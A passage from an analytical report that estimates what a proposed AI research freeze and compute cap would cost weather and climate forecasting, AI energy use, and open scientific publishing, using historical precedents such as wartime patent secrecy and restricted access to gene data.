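Weather services use learned models every day and can check each forecast against the actual weather within days, so the effect of a freeze is easier to judge here than in medicine. Climate models are harder to judge, because nobody can check a projection for 2080 in time to act on the result.

### How computers forecast the weather

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. Computers produce this estimate through data assimilation, which combines a recent short forecast with observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. The forecasting model then divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation from the new state until it reaches the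 end of the forecast. The model uses rougher formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a box.

A learned model usually replaces the repeated calculation but still needs data assimilation to supply its starting state. Most developers train it on ERA5, a record of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reconstructed by fitting a physics model to old observations. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. A 15-day forecast then takes 60 steps, whereas a physics model with steps of seven and a half minutes needs 2,880.

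*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) reports that ECMWF's physics model takes about 30 minutes on 128 supercomputer nodes to produce a ten-day forecast, while GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, takes about one minute on a single AI chip.

GraphCast and other early learned models produced only one forecast, which was often too smooth because their developers had trained them to minimise squared error. If a storm might take either of two tracks, forecasting a weak storm spread across both gives a smaller expected squared error than forecasting a strong storm on just one.

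Forecasters deal with this uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 10 of 50 members bring a storm to the coast, the chance of a landfall is about 20 per cent. To make learned ensembles realistic, developers now often train them on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a single quantity such as temperature, it is

CRPS = (average error of the members) − ½ × (average difference between members)

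and lower is better. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20°C. Two members that both predicted 18°C score 2. Members at 18°C and 22°C have the same average error, but they differ by 4, so they score 0. Members at 14°C and 18°C also differ by 4, but their average error is 4, so they score 2. Averaged over many forecasts, the score is best when the spread of the ensemble matches the real uncertainty.

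Once the network is trained, producing another ensemble member takes only a short run with different random noise. *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) reports that one member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble takes about an hour on 96 processors. The paper's own model, which uses a much coarser grid, takes a few seconds on one chip. This speed makes ensembles of a thousand members practical, which matters most for rare events. A flood with a 1 per cent chance will probably appear in no member of a 50-member ensemble, but in about ten members of a thousand-member ensemble.

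### Accuracy and cost in daily use

ECMWF has run a single learned forecast, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), as a regular service since February 2025 and a 51-member ensemble, AIFS ENS, since July 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physics model's for most variables up to 15 days ahead. Its rain forecasts give up to a day of extra warning. It also predicts tropical cyclone tracks much better, but tends to underestimate the storms' strength.

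The physics model is still better at some things. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson (2025) compared both ensembles with weather station measurements and found that the physics model gave better forecasts of wind speed near the ground. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 millimetres of rain on parts of the southern Alps in 24 hours. Both ensembles warned of an extreme event but underestimated the rain, AIFS ENS by more. Two weeks later, AIFS ENS came closer than the physics model to the temperatures of a French heatwave.

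ECMWF (2025) puts the energy saving from the learned ensemble at about 1,000-fold, but much of this comes from a coarser grid. The learned model, AIFS, has grid points about 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics model. A physics model on the coarser grid would have about 12 times fewer columns of air and could take time steps about three times as long, so it would need roughly 40 times less computation. At equal resolution, the saving might be closer to 25-fold. Still, users get a forecast that is usually more accurate and uses far less electricity.

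DeepMind's GenCast produces ensembles by diffusion, which requires running the network many times for each forecast step. *GenCast* (2023) reports better scores than ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97 per cent of the CRPS comparisons, even when every member started from the same conditions. Microsoft trains Aurora on several kinds of weather and climate data, then adapts it to other tasks, such as forecasting air pollution. Google's NeuralGCM keeps the equations for large-scale air flow and learns only the smaller-scale processes. In the comparison by Rühling Cachay and colleagues, NeuralGCM was about 2 per cent worse than the physics ensemble at predicting mid-level pressure patterns one day ahead and 3 per cent better ten days ahead.

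Efficiency has improved quickly too. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) presents Astra, a model about as accurate as GenCast that cost 9.8 per cent as much to train. On the same chip, a 15-day forecast takes 36 seconds with Astra and 37.5 minutes with GenCast. A single consumer graphics card can produce a 50-member ensemble in 34 minutes, so a weather service without a supercomputer could run its own ensembles. These results come from forecasts for 2020 that started from ERA5 reanalysis data, and Choi and Hong have not yet tested Astra with the starting conditions that forecasters have in real time.

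### Weather models and the training limits

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring above 10^22 FLOP and a ban above 10^24. Weather researchers usually report the number of chips and days they used, so the table converts these figures into FLOP to compare weather models with those limits. Each chip's top speed for 16-bit arithmetic gives an upper limit, and the conversion then assumes, as for AlphaFold 2, that the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed.

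| Model | Chips and training time | FLOP at top speed | FLOP at 40 per cent | Treatment at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Cast | 8.2 H200-days | 7 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^20 | Free |
| Astra | 8 H200s, 56 hours | 1.6 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^20 | Free |
| GenCast | 160 TPU v5-days | 6 × 10^21 | 2.5 × 10^21 | Free |
| Aurora, pretraining | 32 A100s, 2.5 weeks | 1.5 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^21 | Free, but near the limit |
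| AIFS-CRPS, research version of AIFS ENS | 128 H100s, 7 days | 8 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| NeuralGCM, finest version | 256 TPU v4s, 3 weeks | 1.3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| FourCastNet 3 | 3,328 H100-days | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | Monitored |

The training times for Aurora, AIFS and NeuralGCM come from *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) and *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023). FourCastNet 3 is a model from the chip company Nvidia. NeuralGCM's true total is probably well below the figure shown, because AI chips run the physics part of the model less efficiently than they run an ordinary neural network.

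None of these models comes close to the cap, but finer grids could push future models over it. If training compute grows in proportion to the number of grid points, a version of AIFS ENS with points 9 kilometres apart would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP and remain legal. With points 3 kilometres apart, fine enough to represent large thunderstorms, it would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and need an exemption. A tenfold reduction in compute like Astra's would bring it back under the cap, but a broad freeze would prohibit the research needed to find one.

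### What each freeze would withhold

Under both versions of the freeze, weather services would keep AIFS, GenCast and Astra. They could retrain these models on new observations, run larger ensembles and keep improving their physics models. Better physics models can improve forecasts considerably. In 2025, after upgrades at the end of 2024, ECMWF's physics system had its largest gain in skill in over a decade, and its ensemble's errors in near-ground temperature and wind fell by 10 per cent.

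A broad freeze would stop efficiency research in weather forecasting itself, such as the work on U-Cast. Most developers who use CRPS train an ensemble from the start, which takes a lot of computation because the network has to produce several forecasts for each example. Rühling Cachay and colleagues first trained U-Cast to make single forecasts, then used only 15 per cent of the computation to train it to represent uncertainty. This improved a key temperature score by 3.4 per cent compared with using the same computation for ensemble training throughout. A narrow freeze should allow such research, since the research depends on how weather develops and how forecasters measure error.

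However, U-Cast also relied on Muon, a 2024 method for adjusting a network's parameters, designed for language and image models. When the team replaced Muon with the older standard method, errors in forecasts of mid-level pressure one to three days ahead rose by up to 15 per cent. Longer training might have removed the extra error, but it would have used up much of the saving. Weather researchers could keep using Muon after 2026, but under either version of the freeze they would not get its successors.

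Astra would be a harder case for officials. It divides the globe into tiles and, for each tile, selects only eight others to receive information from and eight to send it to. Its forecast for a storm can therefore use conditions thousands of kilometres away without the network comparing every pair of grid points. In a smaller test model, this method, called Kantorovich Attention, reached the same accuracy as full attention 2.4 times faster.

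Choi and Hong suggest that the method could also help in other fields of science and engineering. If it helped chatbots handle long documents, officials could restrict it even under a narrow freeze, as they might restrict faster methods for long DNA sequences. Astra's other main innovation uses a frozen copy of the model to help evaluate the model's forecasts. This would be easier to approve because it is tied more closely to step-by-step forecasting.

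### Climate models need more than efficiency

A weather forecast depends mainly on the initial state of the atmosphere. A climate projection describes the typical weather of a future decade, including its extremes, so it depends on slower influences such as ocean temperatures and greenhouse gases. A model can therefore forecast weather well but fail at projecting climate. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that many learned weather models drift away from realistic climates or become unstable after several months. *WIND* (2026) describes how such models, when started in a warmer world, tend to drift back towards the climate of their training data.

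*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest recent test of learned climate models. Six groups entered eight models, nearly all trained on ERA5 data from years within 1979 to 2014. Each model was given observed sea temperatures and simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, so the last ten years tested it on a slightly warmer period. Most models reproduced the average past climate more closely than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physics model, though GFDL-CM4 had not been fitted to ERA5. Several of the learned models underestimated the recent warming.

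The results diverged much more when the researchers made the whole sea surface 2°C or 4°C warmer. Physics models predict that land will then warm more than the ocean. The high-resolution version of NeuralGCM and a fully learned model called DLESyM came fairly close to this. Two other models predicted warming but no extra warming over land, and three predicted that the land would cool, which is physically implausible.

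There are no observations of such a world, so the comparison assumes that the physics models are roughly right. The test was also unusually strict because the models were not given carbon dioxide levels. Henn and colleagues excluded them because they rise steadily, so a network can use them to work out the date and memorise when particular El Niños occurred. One of the models that missed the warming had reproduced it in an earlier version that was given carbon dioxide levels. DLESyM's success also shows that a model can give a plausible answer without built-in equations.

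More efficient training cannot supply observations of a climate that has not yet occurred. Forty-one years of ERA5 contain about 60,000 states at six-hour intervals, all from a narrow range of climates. Researchers can instead train a network on physics simulations of several climates, as the developers of a model called ACE have done. The network runs much faster than the simulations but also learns their mistakes.

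A freeze would still do some harm. A network that took less computation to train could learn from more detailed simulations, and a faster one could simulate more possible futures. The 1.4° version of NeuralGCM already simulates about 190 years a day on one core of an AI chip. A broad freeze would stop work on hybrid designs like this one, but a narrow freeze would allow most of it. The ban on better chips could matter more than either freeze, because several groups now run physics-based climate models on the same kinds of chips that AI uses.

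### What better forecasts are worth

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers, up to four weeks ahead. Seedlings planted too early can die if the rain stops. Researchers at the University of Chicago tested several models and chose a blend of NeuralGCM, AIFS and historical records, according to Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*. Precision Development, a charity that advises farmers by phone, worked on the messages. Its *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* reports that the forecasts correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's northward advance.

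The Chicago economist Michael Kremer estimates that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. At that ratio, if sending them cost 10 cents per farmer, farmers would gain at least $380 million a season. The ratio is so high partly because text messages are cheap and other organisations had already paid to develop the models. It is a projection, not a measurement of the 2025 harvest, and Kremer's university led the evaluation.

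Nearly all of this benefit would continue during a freeze, because the models already exist and the messages could keep going out. India could also extend the service, and other countries could copy it. According to *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, 30 countries are set to benefit from the wider project.

A freeze would mean losing further improvements in forecasting, and estimates of the value of forecasting in general help to quantify that loss. A 2021 World Bank report, "The Value of Surface-Based Meteorological Observation Data", put the potential benefits of weather prediction at at least about $162 billion a year worldwide, in areas such as farming, transport, energy and disaster management. Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine estimated in "Fatal Errors" (2023) that making American temperature forecasts 50 per cent more accurate would save about 2,200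 lives a year, because people would prepare better for heat and cold.

In the 30-year example, suppose forecasts in 2056 are worth 10 per cent less under the broad freeze than in the baseline. This roughly assumes that AI would otherwise have delivered one more improvement as large as AIFS's improvement over the physics model, and that value rises in proportion to accuracy. If the gap grows steadily from zero, it averages 5 per cent, and the loss is 0.05 × $162 billion × 30, or about $240 billion before discounting. On the same assumptions, about 6,600 more Americans would die over the 30 years. Both losses would be half as large under a narrow freeze if the work it allows would have produced half the improvement.

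The 10 per cent is a judgement, and it may be too low for poor countries, where forecasts have the most room to improve. But weather is chaotic, so small errors in the starting conditions grow and make detailed forecasts useless beyond about two weeks. As forecasts approach that limit, better observations help more than better networks. Even if the gap were 20 per cent, the loss would be about $490 billion over 30 years, a small fraction of the $22 trillion in the lowest medical estimate.

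### Energy per query

AI also uses a lot of electricity, so a freeze might have an environmental benefit to set against these losses. Google found in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. The figure includes cooling and idle chips as well as the chips that answer the prompt, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025). It leaves out the energy used to train the model.

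According to Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint*, energy per prompt fell 33-fold in 12 months and carbon emissions per prompt fell 44-fold. Emissions fell more because the electricity became cleaner. A freeze would prevent only some future savings of this kind, because companies could still distribute prompts better among their existing chips and models.

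The median prompt is a poor guide to AI's total energy use. Ten billion such prompts a day would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year. United Nations University's *AI's Environmental Cost, Made Visible* cites an International Energy Agency projection that all data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than Japan uses in total. Long reasoning, video and software agents can use far more energy than a short text answer. Peters (2025), in *How much energy does AI really use?*, mentions an outside estimate, made without OpenAI's own data, of up to 40 watt-hours per prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5. At that rate, ten billion prompts a day would use 146 terawatt-hours a year.

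### Why a freeze could raise or lower emissions

When a service becomes cheaper, people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect, and it can cancel some or all of the energy saved by greater efficiency. For example, *Google says it dropped the energy cost of AI queries by 33x* points out that Google now runs AI on every search, which it did not do a few years ago.

Total energy is the energy per query, *e*, times the number of queries. Suppose the price of a query falls in proportion to its energy use, and the number of queries is proportional to *e*^(−ε). The exponent ε, the price elasticity of demand, measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. Total energy is then proportional to *e*^(1−ε), so greater efficiency reduces it only if ε is below 1.

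Suppose that without a freeze energy per query would fall tenfold over a decade, and that under a freeze it would stay the same.

| Elasticity, ε | Queries without the freeze, compared with the freeze | Energy without the freeze, compared with the freeze | Effect of the freeze on energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | Half as much | Doubles it |
| 1 | 10 times as many | The same | None |
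| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much | Cuts it by about two-thirds |

Recent growth suggests an elasticity above 1, because data centres have used more electricity even as each answer has needed less. But models have also become more useful, and companies have built data centres in the hope of future demand, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from lower prices. Over 30 years, demand might level off. People would then ask about as many questions under the freeze as without it, but on chips and methods that were decades out of date.

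The compute cap would reduce energy use more reliably. Sixteen H100s could complete the largest legal training run in two years. If each chip needs one kilowatt including cooling, the run would use about 280 megawatt-hours, as much electricity as about 1.2 billion median Gemini prompts. Frontier developers now use far more computation than the cap allows, so they would save most of the energy they spend on training. They might instead use the spare chips to answer more questions with old models.

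Emissions also depend on where the electricity comes from. The United Nations University notes that Google's data-centre emissions fell by 12 per cent even as demand for AI grew. If power grids become much cleaner by the 2040s, extra electricity used late in the freeze will do less damage than the same amount used today.

AI also affects emissions outside data centres. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes new forecasts of sunlight and of wind 100 metres above the ground, which help operators of solar and wind farms predict their output. Better forecasts let a grid keep fewer gas plants on standby. But better AI could also make oil and gas cheaper to find. The available evidence does not show whether either version of the freeze would raise or lower emissions, so the 30-year example counts no net change in emissions from either.

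## Preprints, open code and reproducible research

Machine learning researchers usually share their work first as a preprint, a free public version of a paper that has not yet passed peer review, and often release their code with it. Other researchers can try the method within days. A freeze would restrict this sharing as well as the research itself, so it could also slow work that remained legal.

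### What researchers could no longer share

Both drafts, with slight differences, forbid governments that join from funding, supervising, teaching, publishing or hosting banned research, or helping with it in any other way. A preprint server publishes papers, and a site such as GitHub, where programmers store and share code, would probably count as a host. Each government would also have to set penalties that deter restricted research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

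The list applies only to research that officials class as banned. Neither draft forbids researchers to publish controlled work, but officials must be able to review it, and neither draft sets a deadline for that review. The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does give officials a deadline of 30 days to respond to training runs that developers must report. If they neither respond in that time nor give notice that they need longer, the run may go ahead.

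If everyone obeyed the research ban, there would be little banned work to publish, so the ban on sharing would matter more when someone made a forbidden discovery by accident. For example, a hospital team working on scans might notice that one of its shortcuts speeds up training for any network. Both drafts require governments to set up a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries, so the team would have to report the shortcut and leave it out of its paper.

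The position of teachers is less clear. Both drafts restrict the improvement of methods, which suggests that a lecturer in 2035 could still teach the methods of 2026. But a good course on efficient training also prepares students to find better methods. Officials would have to decide whether an exercise in speeding up a network counts as research.

### One paper on medical scans

Suppose a team at a university hospital trains a network to outline tumours in three-dimensional scans. The network divides each scan into 32,768 small cubes (32 × 32 × 32) and uses attention to calculate how much information each cube should take from every other, which requires about a billion comparisons. The team then finds that each cube needs to be compared with only 512 others, which cuts the number of comparisons 64-fold.

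If attention used to take 70 per cent of the training time, training now takes 31 per cent as long (0.30 + 0.70 / 64), so a nine-day run on eight H100 chips finishes in less than three days. Even the slower run uses only about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so under either draft the team could train its network without permission, and only the new method would cause legal trouble.

Today the team would post a preprint, submit the paper to a conference and release the code. Researchers at another hospital could then run the code on their own scans and find out whether the method works with a different scanner.

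Under the broad freeze, the team probably could not start, because attention is central to frontier AI designs. If officials classed the project as controlled, the team could continue under monitoring, but the second hospital would probably need monitoring too, because repeating the experiment means doing the same research. If officials classed it as banned, no conference could publish the paper and no website could host the code.

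Under the narrow freeze, whether the paper counts as permitted medical research would depend on how the method chooses the 512 cubes. If it uses anatomy, for example by always comparing the left kidney with the right, it is useless for chatbots. If the network learns from data which cubes matter, a chatbot developer could try the same method on long documents.

FlashAttention shows how quickly such methods can spread. Tri Dao and colleagues released it in 2022 to speed up attention by moving less data in and out of a chip's main memory. Within about a year it was part of PyTorch, a software library that medical researchers and chatbot developers both use, so officials could hardly have released it to one group and withheld it from the other.

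Officials might let the team publish its paper but not its code, since anyone can run code immediately, while rebuilding a method from a description takes skill. That compromise would make the work harder to check. "A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research" (2019) describes Edward Raff's attempts to rebuild the methods in 255 papers without using their authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5 per cent. Help from authors made a large difference. Raff wrote to authors with questions about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. Under a freeze, an author who answered such questions about a banned method would break the law.

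### Why cheaper training makes results easier to check

A result is reproducible if other people can repeat the work and get the same answer. To check a claim about a training method, they usually have to train a network themselves, and many universities cannot afford to do that at the scale companies use. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in "The growing influence of industry in AI research" (2023) that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. In 2021, the average industry model was 29 times the size of the average academic one.

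More efficient methods let universities repeat some of this work. Pythia-1B's developers trained the billion-parameter language model on 64 chips in three days. In "$100K or 100 Days" (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues calculated from timed test runs that a university group using better software settings could train the same model on four chips in 18 days, which would take 72 chip-days instead of 192.

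The savings from efficiency research grow over time. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year, an experiment that costs a company $1 million in 2026 will cost about $12,000 in 2030, and a doctoral student might be able to repeat it. Under a freeze it would still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars unless chips with the old designs became much cheaper. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict training methods designed for consumer hardware, which is often all that a small university group has, but only if those methods helped people evade the training limits or build superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

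The compute cap would also let a well-funded university group repeat almost any new training run that a company could legally carry out. The largest legal run would take about 280,000 hours of H100 time and cost about $560,000, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. But nobody could retrain the leading models of 2026, which are above the cap, to find out whether a flaw came from the data or the training method.

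Many machine learning results fail to replicate for reasons unrelated to computing power. One common error is leakage, in which information about the correct answers gets into the training data and makes a model look better than it is. "Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science" (2023), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, lists reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error in studies that predicted civil wars, complex machine learning models did little better than much older statistical methods.

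Medical imaging has had similar trouble. In "nnU-Net Revisited" (2024), Fabian Isensee and colleagues retested newer designs for outlining organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans, many of which had supposedly beaten U-Net, a design from 2015. Their advantage often disappeared once the researchers used enough datasets and gave a well-configured U-Net comparable computing power. A freeze might therefore improve some fields by giving researchers time to check old claims before new ones arrived, though they would still need the code and enough computing power.

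Other AI results are easy to check without training anything. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code, which breaks a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours. The AES result is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what its authors intended. A freeze would do little to hinder either kind of check. It would mostly affect the checking of claims about how to train networks.

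### What happened when access to research changed

Economists have studied several restrictions on research in other fields, all milder than a worldwide ban on a branch of computer science, which has no precedent. In the mildest case, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice and imposed strict terms on academics. In 1998 and 1999, it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that made access free and simple.

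In *Of Mice and Academics* (2009), Murray, Aghion and colleagues followed citations to 2,171 papers that each described a new mouse, 130 of which were covered by the agreements. Citations to the papers on those 130 mice rose by 30 per cent compared with the others, and the effect grew from 22 per cent in the first few years to 43 per cent later. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had not cited a given mouse before rose by 38 per cent, while the 13 per cent rise among earlier users could have been chance. The number of new research keywords rose by 26 per cent. The published version (2016) also reports that openness did not reduce the creation of new mice.

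This suggests that restricting access especially harms research that nobody has planned yet. The case only weakly resembles a freeze, though, because academics could use other mice or accept DuPont's terms.

A second restriction concerned human genes. In 2001 the company Celera released a draft of the human genome that included 1,682 genes the public Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research, but companies had to negotiate a licence for any product. These terms lapsed for each gene once the public project sequenced it, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003.

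Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with others sequenced in 2001. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each and the others had 2.1. Diagnostic tests used 3 per cent of Celera's genes and 5.4 per cent of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had started with genes of known medical interest. Williams therefore also compared two groups of Celera genes that had attracted similar interest beforehand, the 1,047 that became public in 2002 and the 635 that became public in 2003. Across several such tests, Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

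The second comparison is also relevant to whether science would catch up after a freeze. Researchers soon published about as many papers a year on the genes released in 2003 as on those released in 2002, but knowledge of the 2003 genes stayed behind. The results are consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year's research.

The American limits on stem-cell funding were more severe. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. To estimate the effect, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tracked citations to the field's founding papers and compared them with those in RNA interference, another new area of biology. American research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the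 field recovered between 2004 and 2007.

Researchers at elite universities found other sources of money, and many Americans worked with colleagues abroad. A worldwide freeze would close both routes, so the first years of the American limits are a better guide to its effects than the recovery. But the shortfall is measured against research in other countries, some of which may have gained from the limits, so the world as a whole probably lost less than 35 to 40 per cent.

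Wartime patent secrecy came closest to a legal ban on publication. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret, roughly one in 25. Anyone who disclosed such an invention risked two years in prison. The office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, so secrecy might have lasted five years for an invention from 1940 but only a few months for one from 1945.

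Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured the effect of longer secrecy by comparing secret patents with public ones of the same type and year. Among firms outside the government's research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. By another estimate, the 1945 patents received 1.65 times as many citations. The missing citations would mostly have come from inventions made three or four years after the original, which Gross calls a lost generation of follow-on work. The gap then faded.

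Firms with the highest share of secret patents were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and firms without government research contracts. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in DuPont's product catalogues of 1944 and 1946.

Gross found no detectable loss of citations for government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with one another. Controlled research under a freeze might likewise lose less than banned research if officials let approved laboratories exchange results. But the contractors also had a guaranteed customer, and most university groups would not.

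The table shows each result as a loss so that the four cases can be compared. For example, if research rose 30 per cent after access opened, it had been 23 per cent lower before (1 − 1 / 1.30).

| Restriction | What researchers could still do | Loss of follow-on research |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont's mice | Use other mice or accept the company's terms | 23 per cent, or 30 per cent by the long-run estimate |
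| Celera's genes | Use the data for academic research | 20 to 30 per cent |
| Stem-cell funding | Use private, state or foreign money | 35 to 40 per cent at first, in the United States only |
| Wartime patents | Continue the work in secret | 39 per cent for patents from 1940, compared with those from 1945 |

All four studies rely heavily on papers or citations, which are imperfect measures of discovery. None of the restrictions prohibited the research itself, so the figures are a reasonable guide to what happens to legal research when scientists lose easy access to one another's methods. They are of little use for estimating the effect of a ban, under which the prohibited work would stop altogether.

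### Atomic secrets and exported code

Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for controlling ideas as well as equipment. One is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about making nuclear weapons what lawyers call "born secret". It was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even someone with no connection to the government, until officials released it. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that private companies could build a civilian nuclear industry.

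It is uncertain whether this doctrine is compatible with the right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a nuclear weapon requires rare materials as well as knowledge. A faster training method may require only an ordinary computer, so officials would have a stronger reason to keep it secret but less chance of succeeding.

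The other precedent, US export controls on encryption, is closer to machine learning. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1994 the State Department ruled that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* could be exported without a licence, but that a floppy disk containing source code printed in the book could not. Officials applying a narrow freeze might likewise allow a paper on medical scans but restrict its code.

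Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged US export rules in court. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was protected speech, but it withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before a final judgment. American researchers could study and teach cryptography throughout. A ban on teaching and publishing AI methods would go much further, and American courts might strike down parts of it.

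### Research is already becoming less open

A freeze should be compared with the openness researchers would have without it, which is less than they had a decade ago. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, training data and training computation. Other leading companies also keep many of their methods secret. A ban on publication would deprive the public of future work by universities and by companies that still publish, such as DeepSeek, but not of methods that are already secret.

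Preprint servers have also begun to limit what they accept. Since 1 October 2026 arXiv, the main server for machine learning papers, has allowed each submitter only two papers a month. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap in its announcement, "Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI". Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more papers with little in them. *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October. The cap is very different from a freeze, since a researcher who reaches the limit can wait a month or post the paper elsewhere.

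Security worries have led to stricter limits. In July 2026, Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and weakened AES, noting that they affected no system in use. On 5 December, in their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography", the two companies said they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses they had found. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. If such restrictions spread, the baseline will already include some of the losses Gross measured, so a freeze will add less to them.

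### Could the damage outside AI stay small?

Supporters of a freeze hope it would do negligible damage outside AI, and the history of patent secrecy gives them some reason to. Gross identified about 19,000 patent applications that wartime officials examined and left public, compared with 8,475 that they ordered secret. Between 2005 and 2015, only 1,171 of 5.8 million applications received secrecy orders. The wartime orders also seem to have kept ideas from spreading, because new terms from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only after the orders ended.

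Scher and colleagues add that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. That may be true of work at the frontier, but officials would have to examine papers by many more people to identify the restricted research. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. If officials wrongly held back 2 per cent of that number each year, they would block over 400 legitimate papers annually from a single conference.

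Officials would also have reasons to be too strict. If they approved a dangerous method, the mistake might become obvious, but few people would notice a medical paper that never appeared. One wartime account described a natural tendency to "play it safe" by leaving secrecy orders in place. Researchers would be cautious too. A young radiologist might reasonably avoid a subject close to the restricted topics, because both drafts suggest interviewing people who work near them and checking where those people are employed. The treaty adds checks on their whereabouts.

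The estimate of this extra loss in the 30-year example should count only research that would remain legal. Suppose the restrictions on sharing affect 4 per cent of legal research, about the share of patent applications that wartime secrecy covered, and reduce its output by 25 per cent, in line with the studies of mice and genes. Science would lose 1 per cent of its output each year, or 0.3 years of discovery over the freeze. If the restrictions affected 10 per cent of legal research and reduced its output by 40 per cent, the loss would be 1.2 years.

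The 4 per cent is a guess, because the share would depend on how clearly officials defined banned research and how quickly they answered questions. In the central case, science already loses 3.2 years of discovery to slower AI under the broad freeze and 1.6 under the narrow one. The example's additional 0.3 years is well within the uncertainty of both figures, so they stay the same. The damage would be small for science as a whole but much larger in fields such as medical imaging, where researchers often adapt general AI methods and depend on one another's code.

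## Adding up the economic loss

The losses described so far are in different units, including years of discovery, early deaths and the value of better forecasts. One way to reach an economic total is to convert each loss into money, do the same for law, software, retail and every other sector that uses AI, and add up the results. The other is to use a growth model to estimate how much AI would raise output across the whole economy, and then estimate how much of that rise a freeze would prevent.

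A sum of losses by sector is easier to check than a growth model, because a meteorologist can dispute the weather figure without knowing anything about drugs. But it leaves out every use that nobody thought to list. A growth model includes those uses in principle, though only within a single productivity figure that doesn't show where the gains come from.

Adding the two totals would count many gains twice. If a better monsoon forecast earns an Indian farmer an extra $50, that $50 appears in both the weather estimate and India's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. The gains from faster science overlap with GDP in the same way, since most discoveries reach people as products that firms sell.

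Health losses overlap much less with lost GDP. GDP includes the wages a patient earns after she recovers, but not what being alive is worth to her. The safest total is therefore the lost output from a growth model plus only the part of the health loss that isn't lost earnings.

### Forecasts that rely mostly on existing AI

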